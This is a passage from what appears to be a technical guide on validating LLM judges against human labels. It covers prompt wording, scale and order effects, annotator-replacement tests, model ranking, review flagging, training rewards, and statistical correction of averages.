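The rewriting test makes it unlikely that the judge had only learned to recognise particular phrases but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't rule out shortcuts that survive a paraphrase. For example, models may tend to raise several generic objections where a philosopher would develop one, and a rewrite would keep that pattern. A stricter test would calculate the error separately for pairs in which models wrote both critiques, since the judge couldn't use authorship to choose between them.

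#### What an improvement from training proves

The researchers reasonably conclude that models can judge conceptual arguments better than an ordinary prompt reveals. A model is unlikely to learn what counts as begging the question, or why the Aunt Dahlia argument fails, from a few hundred numerical ratings without explanations. It more likely learned these ideas from its original training data, and the ratings helped it use them or match the experts' strictness. An improvement after training on the ratings is therefore poor evidence that the model lacked the concepts beforehand.

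The improvement doesn't prove that the judge now uses the concepts, either. Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so the judge may have learned her particular standards. Testing it on critiques that other experts rated independently would show how much of the improvement carries over. Training it on some subjects, such as ethics, and testing it on another, such as decision theory, would show whether it had learned something general about arguments.

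For a judge with a negative correlation, improvement after training is even weaker evidence about whether the judge has the concepts, because training could correct the ranking just by teaching the model to give low scores where it used to give high ones. A lack of improvement doesn't show that the concepts are absent either, because the training may have been too short. In the Mandarin test above, three passes through the data reduced the error by about 15%, and twelve passes reduced it by 44%.

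## Testing whether the prompt is responsible

The tests of style and knowledge leave the judge's instructions (the "judge prompt") unchanged, so a team could blame the model for a fault in the judge prompt. "Within-prompt correlation" still means correlation across answers to the same question.

A change to the judge prompt can reverse a ranking, rather than just add noise, only if it affects what the judge rewards or which end of the scale it treats as good. In the earlier formula, $a+br$, the prompt can change the weights $a$ (for quality) and $b$ (for polish or another proxy). The judge in that example had weights of $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$ and a correlation of −0.14. A prompt that changed the weights to $a=0.3$ and $b=0.2$ would raise the correlation to +0.22 with the same model and answers.

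| Part of the prompt | How it could reverse a ranking |
|---|---|
| Wording | It asks how well a proposal argues that it is feasible, and weak proposals argue more persuasively |
| Scale | The judge treats 1 as first place, but the rubric treats it as the lowest score |
| Rubric detail | It rewards listing risks, and the least feasible studies have the most risks to list |
| Examples | The high-scoring examples are all long, and the longer answers in the test set are worse |
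| Order of answers | The judge favours the first answer, and the better one usually comes second |
| Surrounding context | It includes another grader's verdict, and the judge follows it when it is wrong |
| Several criteria at once | The feasibility score follows the clarity score, and the clearest proposals are the least feasible |

### Wording

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often judges change their verdicts when only the wording of the instruction changes. It gave 25 judges 880 items from datasets with human labels, under two differently worded instructions. Each judge also received each instruction twice, because some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't. Beyond that variation, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges scored coherence from 1 to 5, but by only 3.4 to 5.7 points on the other three tasks, which had two possible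 answers. Llama 3 8B's coherence scores were identical when the prompt was repeated, but a third of them changed when it was reworded.

These figures count any change of score as disagreement, even when a judge becomes one point stricter on everything, which leaves the ranking intact. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) also checked the scores against human ratings. They tested five models with an original prompt and four paraphrases for each kind of judging. Fleiss' $\kappa$, a version of $\kappa$ for more than two sets of ratings, was 0.89 across five runs of an unchanged prompt. Across paraphrases, it averaged between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the criterion. Yet on the three datasets with public human ratings, the best prompt's correlation with people was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. Paraphrasing changed many scores but had little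 effect overall on how good the judges were.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) similarly reports that leaving the list of valid scores out of a prompt changed about 30% of scores by one point, while agreement with people stayed largely stable.

A paraphrase that asks for the same thing is therefore unlikely to turn a correlation of +0.4 negative. It could easily push a correlation of +0.01 below zero, but that change would mean little. There is less evidence about hard dimensions, because two of the three datasets with human ratings consist of general conversation.

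Rankings of models can be more fragile. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under five paraphrases, the order never changed on one dialogue task, but on factual questions from SQuAD v2 the average $\tau$ between the rankings was only 0.18. The models may have been almost equally accurate there, in which case small changes in the scores could reorder them.

Running each prompt several times helps separate the effect of wording from chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions and found that their majority verdicts differed on several questions. Even a majority of 20 runs can change by chance on a borderline question, so wording may not have caused every difference.

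### Scale and rubric detail

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the two groups' average scores using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which, unlike Pearson's $r$, falls when one group scores higher than the other. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

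The advantage is modest and doesn't hold for every task. On MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale did best, at 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5, although each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The students changed scales along with the judges, so some of the difference may come from the human scores. A team with existing labels can change only the judge's scale, and this study didn't test that change separately.

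The lowest ICC for any benchmark on any scale was 0.404, so changing the scale never brought the judges' average close to a reversed ranking. Individual judges can be more sensitive to the scale. The agreement between Mistral 7B's scores on the three scales was 0.939 when it rated how similar two sentences were, but only 0.479 on MT-Bench.

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also affect a judge's choices. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the definitions of the five scores so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would have chosen each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Reordering the scores alone changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, even when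 average correlations stayed similar. A stable correlation therefore doesn't show that the order is harmless when a judge is used to choose between drafts.

The content of the rubric has a clearer effect on agreement with people. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) removed parts of a judge prompt and had two models score each answer five times. The table gives the correlation between the average score and human ratings, with Krippendorff's $\alpha$ across the five runs in brackets.

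| Judge prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 (0.908) | 0.641 (0.806) |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 (0.909) | 0.555 (0.807) |
| Criteria only | 0.638 (0.921) | 0.581 (0.824) |
| Neither | 0.487 (0.896) | 0.346 (0.758) |

GPT-4o's scores were almost as consistent without either aid as with both, but they correlated much less strongly with human scores. A team that checked only consistency would have missed most of the harm from removing the aids.

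More text doesn't always help, however. Defining only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as defining all five. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before scoring made almost no difference when it had the criteria and the reference (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made scores steadier across prompts but barely improved the judge's ability to tell answers apart. To help on a hard dimension, extra text probably has to contain knowledge the judge lacks, like the specialists' guidance in DEER.

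### Grading criteria together or separately

When one prompt asks for several scores, the judge's opinion of an easy dimension can influence its score on a hard one, which is called a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges grade one criterion at a time for this reason. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) suggests that long descriptions of several traits may also interfere with each other and make the judge too strict.

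It isn't clear that LLM judges have a stronger halo effect than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the answer depended on the calibration method. In a joint calibration on one set of essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters.

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, found that the best way to use criteria depends on the task. They took requests from a company's internal AI platform and had a model write a checklist for each one. DeepSeek-V3 then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used $\kappa$ to measure its agreement with expert annotators. They averaged three runs and showed each pair in both orders.

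| Judging method | Summarisation | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checklist | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall verdict, with checklist as guidance | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Grade each criterion, then combine by a fixed rule | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Grade each criterion, then give an overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Grading each criterion and then giving an overall verdict raised $\kappa$ from 0.49 to 0.79 on content generation, but lowered it slightly on summarisation. The judge probably applied some of the summarisation criteria differently from the annotators. The checklists themselves don't seem to have been at fault, because when people graded the same criteria, the fixed rule reproduced their overall verdicts with a $\kappa$ of 0.85.

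The judge graded all the criteria in one request, so this study doesn't show whether separate requests would reduce a halo effect. To test that, a team can have the judge score the hard dimension in a separate request. If the correlation changes from negative to positive, the other criteria were probably influencing the score.

### Order and context

Position bias can reverse a ranking if the better answers tend to appear in the same place. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first answer in 60% of pairs and is right in 70% of the rest. It will be right 88% of the time when the better answer comes first, but only 28% of the time when it comes second. If each order is equally common, its accuracy is 58%. But if the team always shows a product's old version first, and the new version is better in 80% of pairs, the same judge's accuracy falls to 40%.

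If the correct answer always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer looks perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because it had this flaw. That version also had an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge seem less stable than it was.

Showing every pair in both orders balances the positions but, as in TASTE, doesn't make an order-sensitive judge accurate. Calculating accuracy separately for each order is also worthwhile, since a judge like the one above is nearly useless even though its overall accuracy is better than chance.

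Other material in the prompt can also influence the judge, such as the research question in TASTE or the other system's verdict in the entity-alignment study. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests the influence of the score attached to a reference answer. A team can remove these items one at a time and recalculate the correlation after each removal. It can also replace graded examples with others that have the same scores but different lengths and styles.

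### Repeated runs

Some variation has nothing to do with the prompt. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, agreement between identical runs was 0.89 with the temperature close to zero, but 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the models checked summaries against their source articles, Krippendorff's $\alpha$ between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.79 for Qwen 3 32B. On MT-Bench, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

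Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a typical single run. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier see this as a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but the loss was no larger than the usual variation between runs. Yamauchi and colleagues found a clearer benefit from sampling. GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments was 0.635 without sampling and 0.666 when they averaged five sampled scores.

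*Rating Roulette* also reports some negative $\alpha$ values for agreement between LLM judges and people on fluency. Like a negative $\kappa$ on a numerical scale, a negative $\alpha$ doesn't establish a reversed ranking.

Averaging can't correct errors that a judge repeats every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the study whose nine annotators agreed almost perfectly (a mean correlation of 0.967), two small judges scored 300 answers three times each:

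| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Pearson's $r$ with people | Average bias (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | +9.5 |

The more consistent judge agreed less with people. The scores were so repeatable that more runs would mostly have reproduced the same errors. The judges are small and GPT-2, an old model, wrote the answers, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Neither judge ranked the answers backwards overall, but a judge that did could be just as repeatable.

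### A procedure for testing the prompt

A team can vary several parts of the prompt at once and calculate a separate correlation for each combination:

1. Write four versions of the instructions. Check that they use the same labels, that a high score is good in all of them, and that people who know the dimension think they ask for the same thing.
2. Choose two scales, such as 0–5 and 0–10, and define at least the top and bottom scores on each.
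3. Use both orders. For pairwise grading, swap the answers. For pointwise grading, list the score definitions from lowest to highest and then from highest to lowest.
4. Run every combination three times, with the settings the judge will have in actual use.
5. For each combination, average the three runs and calculate the within-prompt correlation with the human scores. Also calculate it for each run, to see how much it varies by chance.

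For pointwise grading, this gives $4\times2\times2=16$ cells and 48 scores per answer, or 9,600 scores for 200 answers. Pairwise grading doesn't need the two scales, so it has eight cells, each with its own pairwise accuracy. Adding all the remaining factors (rubric detail, examples, context and separate criteria) would make the grid very large, so the team can test them by changing one at a time in a single version of the prompt.

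A cluster bootstrap over whole questions gives a confidence interval for the difference between two prompts. Comparing the cells' separate intervals is a poorer test of that difference because all the cells use the same answers and human labels.

#### An invented example

Suppose a team has human feasibility scores for 200 proposed studies, four for each of 50 research questions. It tests two judges with these instructions:

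- **A:** "How feasible is this study?"
- **B:** "How likely is it that a competent team could carry out this study?"
- **C:** "How convincingly does this proposal show that the study is feasible?"
- **D:** "How strong is the case for this study's feasibility?"

The within-prompt correlations below are invented. "Up" means the rubric lists the lowest score first, and "down" means it lists the highest first.

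| Judge and wording | 0–5, up | 0–5, down | 0–10, up | 0–10, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, A | +0.24 | +0.21 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Judge 1, B | +0.28 | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.29 |
| Judge 1, C | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Judge 1, D | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Judge 2, A | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| Judge 2, B | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Judge 2, C | −0.29 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.26 |
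| Judge 2, D | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.16, so the change of sign for Judge 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. Scale and order barely affect the correlation, which leaves the wording as the explanation. The judge rates the study itself under A and B, but the argument for the study under C and D. The team had treated these as paraphrases, but a persuasive proposal for an impossible study should score low on A and could reasonably score high on C. The negative correlation under C and D is therefore a fault in the prompt. The team should use A or B and confirm the positive correlation on new labels.

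Averaging Judge 1's scores over all four wordings would be a mistake because the positive and negative correlations would nearly cancel out. Averaging is more useful when the prompts all measure the same thing. Subasic and colleagues found that averaging over five paraphrases gave correlations of 0.54 to 0.55 with people, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original prompts. They acknowledge that some of the gains may come from judging each answer several times rather than from the different wordings.

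Judge 2's correlation is negative in all 16 cells, so wording, scale and order are unlikely to be the cause. The team should stop paraphrasing the prompt and check whether the judge is relying on a proxy or lacks knowledge it needs. Changing the rubric's content might still help. The 16 correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same sample. If it contains unusual proposals or bad labels, they would affect every cell, and only new answers and labels can rule that out.

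If the correlations had fallen on both sides of zero and varied no more between wordings than between repeated runs, there would be no evidence of a reversal under any wording. The judge would be of little use for ranking these proposals.

### Choosing a prompt without overfitting

If a team tests 16 combinations and reports the correlation of the one that agrees best with people, that figure will usually be too high. Suppose all 16 prompts have a true correlation of zero, and the team has 50 independent labelled answers. If the prompts' errors were also independent, the best of the 16 would have an average correlation of about +0.25. Similar prompts make overlapping errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Picking the worst prompt can likewise exaggerate a failure, because its correlation would average about −0.25.

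The prompt wording that does best on one dataset may have no real advantage. Subasic and colleagues found that a different wording could come first on another dataset, and that the confidence intervals for the five prompts' ranks overlapped completely. Differences between methods can be more substantial. Tsymboi and colleagues chose the best of four methods for each task, so their 0.79 may be somewhat optimistic, but 0.30 is a large increase to get just from choosing among four methods.

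Small validation sets make the problem worse. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) compared judging methods using human ratings of a scenario with 23 turns, then applied the best method to three further scenarios. Human ratings of some of the new dialogues would indicate the method's accuracy there better than its score on the original 23 turns.

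The remedy is to divide the labelled data before testing any prompts. The team uses one part to choose the wording, scale, rubric and examples, and keeps the other for a single test of the chosen prompt. All the answers to the same question should go into the same part, because otherwise the prompt may be tuned to questions that appear in the final test. Any examples in the judge prompt must also come from the first part.

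With 300 labelled answers, for instance, the team might use 100 for tuning and hold out 200, because the number of held-out answers affects how precise the published correlation will be. The team should report the correlation on the held-out answers even if it is lower than the one from tuning. If a disappointing result leads the team to rewrite the prompt, the held-out answers become tuning data, and the team needs newly labelled answers to test the new prompt.

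## Deciding what the judge may be used for

A judge can be good enough for one use and harmful in another, so a team needs to decide separately for each dimension and each use.

| Use | What the judge must get right | Effect of a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing annotators | The score of each answer | Wrong labels enter the data |
| Ranking models | The order of the models' average scores | Worse models may come out ahead |
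| Flagging cases for review | Which answers are bad | Flagged answers contain fewer failures than the rest |
| Training reward | The order of answers to the same prompt, including answers the model hasn't written yet | The model learns to write worse answers |

### Replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three people to label the same set of items, usually 50 to 100 items.

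1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how close that annotator's label is to the other annotators' labels, and how close the judge's label is.
2. Calculate $w_J$, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out annotator, and $w_H$, the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Choose a cost allowance $\varepsilon$, because the judge is cheaper. The recommended values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
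4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $w_J > w_H-\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the judge succeeds. A judge with a winning rate of at least 0.5 passes.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge is closer on 16, the left-out annotator is closer on 22, and they tie on 62. Then $w_J$ is 0.78 and $w_H$ is 0.84, a gap of 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.062. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, $t=(0.06-0.20)/0.062\approx-2.3$, so the judge beats this annotator, at least before the correction in step 5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $t$ is about −0.65, so the judge doesn't beat this annotator.

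The allowance matters just as much in real data. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. A team should therefore fix the allowance before it sees any results. The recommended values are largest when the annotators are experts, whose labels cost the most. But a wrong score may also do the most harm on a hard dimension, which is a reason to choose a smaller allowance there.

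With the recommended allowances, nine of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed under some prompt. The results for separate dimensions were more mixed. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but on four of the other nine dimensions no model passed. In SummEval, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.

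#### How a bad judge can pass

The test compares labels, not rankings, so it can pass a judge with a negative correlation. Suppose three annotators agree on 400 summaries, giving 356 a 5 and the other 44 a 2. A judge misses every weak summary, giving all 44 a 5, and gives 20 of the good ones a 4. Its correlation with the annotators is −0.08, but it ties with each annotator on 84% of the items, so the gap is 0.16. With 400 items and an allowance of 0.2, that gap is small enough to pass.

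Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answers 5 could pass on labels like these. In SummEval, people gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency. Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's over the whole dataset, but it passed on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the items so that each label counts equally. In the invented example, this would raise the gap from 0.16 to 0.53, and the judge would fail. Reporting a rank correlation alongside the winning rate would also expose the problem.

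#### When different people label different items

Many teams can't get the same three experts to label everything. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the test to this situation. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's $\alpha$ with and without the replacement. It repeats this on resampled items, and the judge passes if

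$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}}-\alpha_{\text{human}}+0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}})>0$$

in at least 95% of the resamples. The last term is the allowance, which lets the judge increase human disagreement by up to 10%.

The test doesn't use the annotators' identities, and in simulations the results hardly changed even when each annotator labelled a single item. The test does need enough items with at least three labels each. With 100 such items, it accepted 88% of simulated judges that were more accurate than the annotators, and with 200 it accepted 98%. At every sample size, it accepted fewer than 5% of judges that were less accurate than the annotators.

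So a decision needs roughly 300 labels. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 111 of them to pass. This figure excludes judges that failed with 300, and a borderline judge may need more. Other questions require more labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for reliable tests with many common metrics.

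Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

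No judge passed on a dataset about persuasion. The worst, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, lowered $\alpha$ from 0.31 to 0.01. One of the three pairs of labels in the mixed set still compares two people, so the judge's average agreement with a person must have been roughly $(3\times0.01-0.31)/2=-0.14$. Like other negative $\alpha$ values, this may reflect a difference in strictness rather than a reversed ranking.

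Neither test means much when people hardly agree. A judge that answers at random lowers $\alpha$ by about two thirds, a loss that falls within the allowance when $\alpha_{\text{human}}$ is below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. That would rule out the law students' labels, which have an $\alpha$ of 0.09, and the first set of TASTE labels, where 53% agreement is only 0.06 after correcting for chance.

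### Ranking models

A judge that makes many mistakes on individual answers can still rank models well if the mistakes cancel out in the averages. More verdicts then make the ranking more reliable. They don't help if the judge systematically favours the wrong model.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) separates these two cases. It covers 23 pairs of systems where people clearly preferred one system to the other, and measures how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably reach the same preference.

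| Source of verdicts | Pairs needing 25 | Pairs needing 50 or 100 | Pairs never settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Majority of the five judges | 18 | 2 | 3 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than people did to settle many pairs, so they were very well suited to this job. Luna failed to settle 16 of the 23 pairs, because its verdicts either favored the system that people liked less or were split too evenly to give a result at the sample sizes tested. It is therefore not worth collecting more verdicts from Luna on those pairs.

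Two of the cheapest models did best and Opus, a much stronger model, did worse, so general ability is a poor guide to choosing a judge. Good results on another benchmark aren't enough to choose one either. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that their ranks shifted by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another.

### Flagging cases for review

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 is a failure, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 1% of good answers, then its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 8%. If precision is below the overall failure rate, the judge's flags are negatively correlated with failures, and reviewers would find more failures by picking the same number of answers at random than by checking the flagged ones.

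*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, dealt with false alarms. It used 21 LLM judges, each checking for one kind of failure, such as flattery or a factual error. On 2,482 invented test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6% precision). After the team changed them, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct (49%).

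The original judges were imprecise, but they probably weren't reversed. Each of the 21 judges evaluated every case, for a total of about 52,000 verdicts. If the 43 correct flags are close to the true number of failures, a verdict picked at random had about a 0.08% chance of being about a real failure. The original flags were correct several times more often than that.

The team made three changes:

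- **Repeated runs.** For most judges, an answer now fails only if the same model fails it in every run, up to five times. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost low.
- **A different model for some judges.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did best on tone and teaching quality, and GPT-5.4 on checks of structure and mathematics.
- **Softer rubrics.** The old rubric for flattery failed any response with three phrases of strong praise close together, even if it also contained specific corrections. The new one requires the flattery to be unmistakable and to dominate the response.

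Counting an answer as a failure only if the judge fails it in every run reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. If the runs are independent, a judge that wrongly fails a good answer 20% of the time will do so in all five runs only 0.03% of the time. But a judge that catches a real failure 90% of the time will catch it in all five runs only 59% of the time. The team therefore also tested the judges on 570 invented cases of severe failure, and the final versions caught all of them.

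The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them. It checked the first set of flags partly with fixed rules, but the second entirely by hand. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new judges miss. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable because a separate system handles urgent safety problems, and they advise against using the method for front-line moderation.

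Overall accuracy would hide such misses. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested LLM judges as checkers of a grammar benchmark in which people rejected 5.5% of the items. A panel of LLMs was right about 95% of the time, but a checker that never flagged anything would have been right 94.5% of the time. The panel caught only 11% of the rejected items, while a single person caught 47%.

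### Using the judge as a training reward

A judge with a negative correlation does the most damage as a reward, because training searches much harder for high scores than a person choosing among a few drafts. Put the judge's score and the true quality on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with a within-prompt correlation of $r$. Favouring answers by their judge score then changes average quality by

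$$\Delta Q=r\,\Delta J$$

where $\Delta J$ is the increase in the average judge score. Picking the judge's favourite of four drafts raises the score by about 1.03 standard deviations. With $r=-0.3$, quality falls by 0.31. Training that raised the score by 3 would lower quality by 0.9. The formula is only a rough guide to real training, but it shows why more effective training would make the result worse.

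The correlation can also change during training. A judge that weights quality at 0.1 and polish at 0.6 may have a positive correlation at the start. If polish is easier to improve, the model will mostly learn polish, and quality may decline as a result. The validation sample can't show this because it contains no answers from the trained model.

Mistakes in a training reward are also harder to undo. A team can fix a bad ranking of models by grading the stored answers again, but it may have to repeat the training if the reward was bad. When a reward adds up scores for several dimensions, a reversed score for feasibility works against the useful scores for accuracy and clarity.

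This use should therefore have the strictest standard. A reasonable minimum is a within-prompt correlation whose whole confidence interval is above zero, with new human labels for answers sampled during training. If the correlation falls towards zero, the team should stop using that dimension as a reward.

### Whether to reverse a negative score

If a judge picks the worse answer 60% of the time on a test set, reversing its choices makes them right 60% of the time on that set. Whether reversing them also works on other answers depends on why the correlation was negative.

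If the scale simply ran the wrong way, reversing it is the correct fix. Reversal can also work if the judge consistently rewards something that experts penalise. But if the judge relies on a proxy, reversal can help on one set of answers and hurt on another. Reversing the judge that puts most weight on polish would change its correlation from −0.14 to +0.14 where polished answers tend to be worse, but from +0.34 to −0.34 where they tend to be better. The reversed score would be even worse as a training reward, because it would penalise quality directly as well as polish.

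In TASTE, for example, reversing Claude Fable 5's choices would have raised its accuracy from 22% to 78% on pairs of proposals for the same question, but lowered it from 69% to 31% on the other pairs.

A team that wants to reverse a judge's score should choose the rule first, then test it on new questions, on answers from models outside the original sample, and with differently worded judge prompts. Before reversal, the score should have a clearly negative correlation with the human labels in every test. Detecting a correlation of −0.2 takes about 194 independent answers, so separate samples for new questions and new models would need nearly 400 labelled answers. Reversing the score would then give a correlation of +0.2. If the scores are normally distributed, a judge with that correlation would pick the better of two answers only about 56% of the time, so paying people to grade the dimension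 will often be a better use of the money.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A judge with a negative correlation can still help to estimate an average, such as the mean feasibility score of one model's proposals. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023. People label a random sample of $n$ answers, and the judge scores those answers and $N$ others. One version of the estimate is

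$$\hat\theta=\bar H_n+\lambda\,(\bar J_N-\bar J_n)$$

The first term is the average human score. The term in brackets is how much higher the judge scored the unlabelled answers than the labelled ones, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that difference. If the judge scores everything two points too high, the extra points cancel out.

The weight that gives the most precise estimate is

$$\lambda=\rho\,\frac{s_H}{s_J}\times\frac{N}{n+N}$$

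where $s_H$ and $s_J$ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and $\rho$ here is their ordinary (Pearson) correlation. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{s_H^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

The correlation appears squared, so its sign doesn't matter. When $\rho$ is negative, $\lambda$ is negative too, and a high score from the judge lowers the estimate.

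Suppose people give 100 proposals an average score of 3.4. The judge gives the same proposals an average of 3.9 and another 1,900 proposals an average of 4.1, and the two sets of scores are equally spread out.

| Correlation | Weight $\lambda$ | Corrected average | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.76 | 3.55 | 255 |
| −0.3 | −0.285 | 3.34 | 109 |

The good judge is worth about 155 extra human labels, and the judge with a correlation of −0.3 is worth only about nine. The team also has to estimate the weight from the data. If they fixed it at 1, the second judge would make the estimate much worse, equivalent to one from only 38 human labels. In a small sample, errors in estimating the weight could cancel a gain of nine labels.

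This explains the advice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* against using a judge whose squared correlation is below 0.2. At 0.2, even an unlimited number of judge scores would help no more than collecting 25% more human labels. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, even with a strong judge, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In the formula above, saving half requires a correlation of about 0.71.

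To compare two models, the team needs a random sample of each model's outputs labelled by humans, because the judge may be biased towards one of the models. The correction applies only to averages, so a developer can't use it to decide which of two drafts is better. It also doesn't make the judge safe to use as a reward.

### Comparing the repairs

The best repair depends on the cause of the disagreement.

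| Repair | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | The judge lacks facts and there is a correct answer | They may reject good answers of another kind |
| Expert training data | The judge applies different standards | The judge may learn one expert's habits |
| A panel of judges | The judges make different mistakes | Shared mistakes remain |
| Human grading | The dimension is hard and nothing else has worked | It is slow and expensive |

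Reference answers have some of the best evidence behind them (Krumdick et al.), but they are less suitable for dimensions such as feasibility.

Even a small number of expert ratings can help. Training on a few hundred of them greatly reduced one judge's errors on conceptual arguments. Far fewer labels helped in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), which used programs written by a model to grade search results. With 16 human labels per topic, the programs' agreement with people rose by between 0.096 and 0.166 on Krippendorff's $\alpha$. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels probably showed where people drew the line between grades, which the written guidelines left unclear. Labels also helped ordinary LLM judges. For a new topic, a team could start with one well-chosen example of each grade before paying for a large training set.

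Panels have a weaker record. The panel in the clinical study had an average $\tau$ of −0.067, worse than two of its three members. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median score of three LLM judges was never more accurate than the best single judge, and was up to 12.8 percentage points less accurate. This comparison somewhat favoured the single judge, because the researchers chose it using the same data. The judges often made the same mistakes. The median gave the same wrong answer on 73 of the 84 items that another type of model had confidently got wrong.

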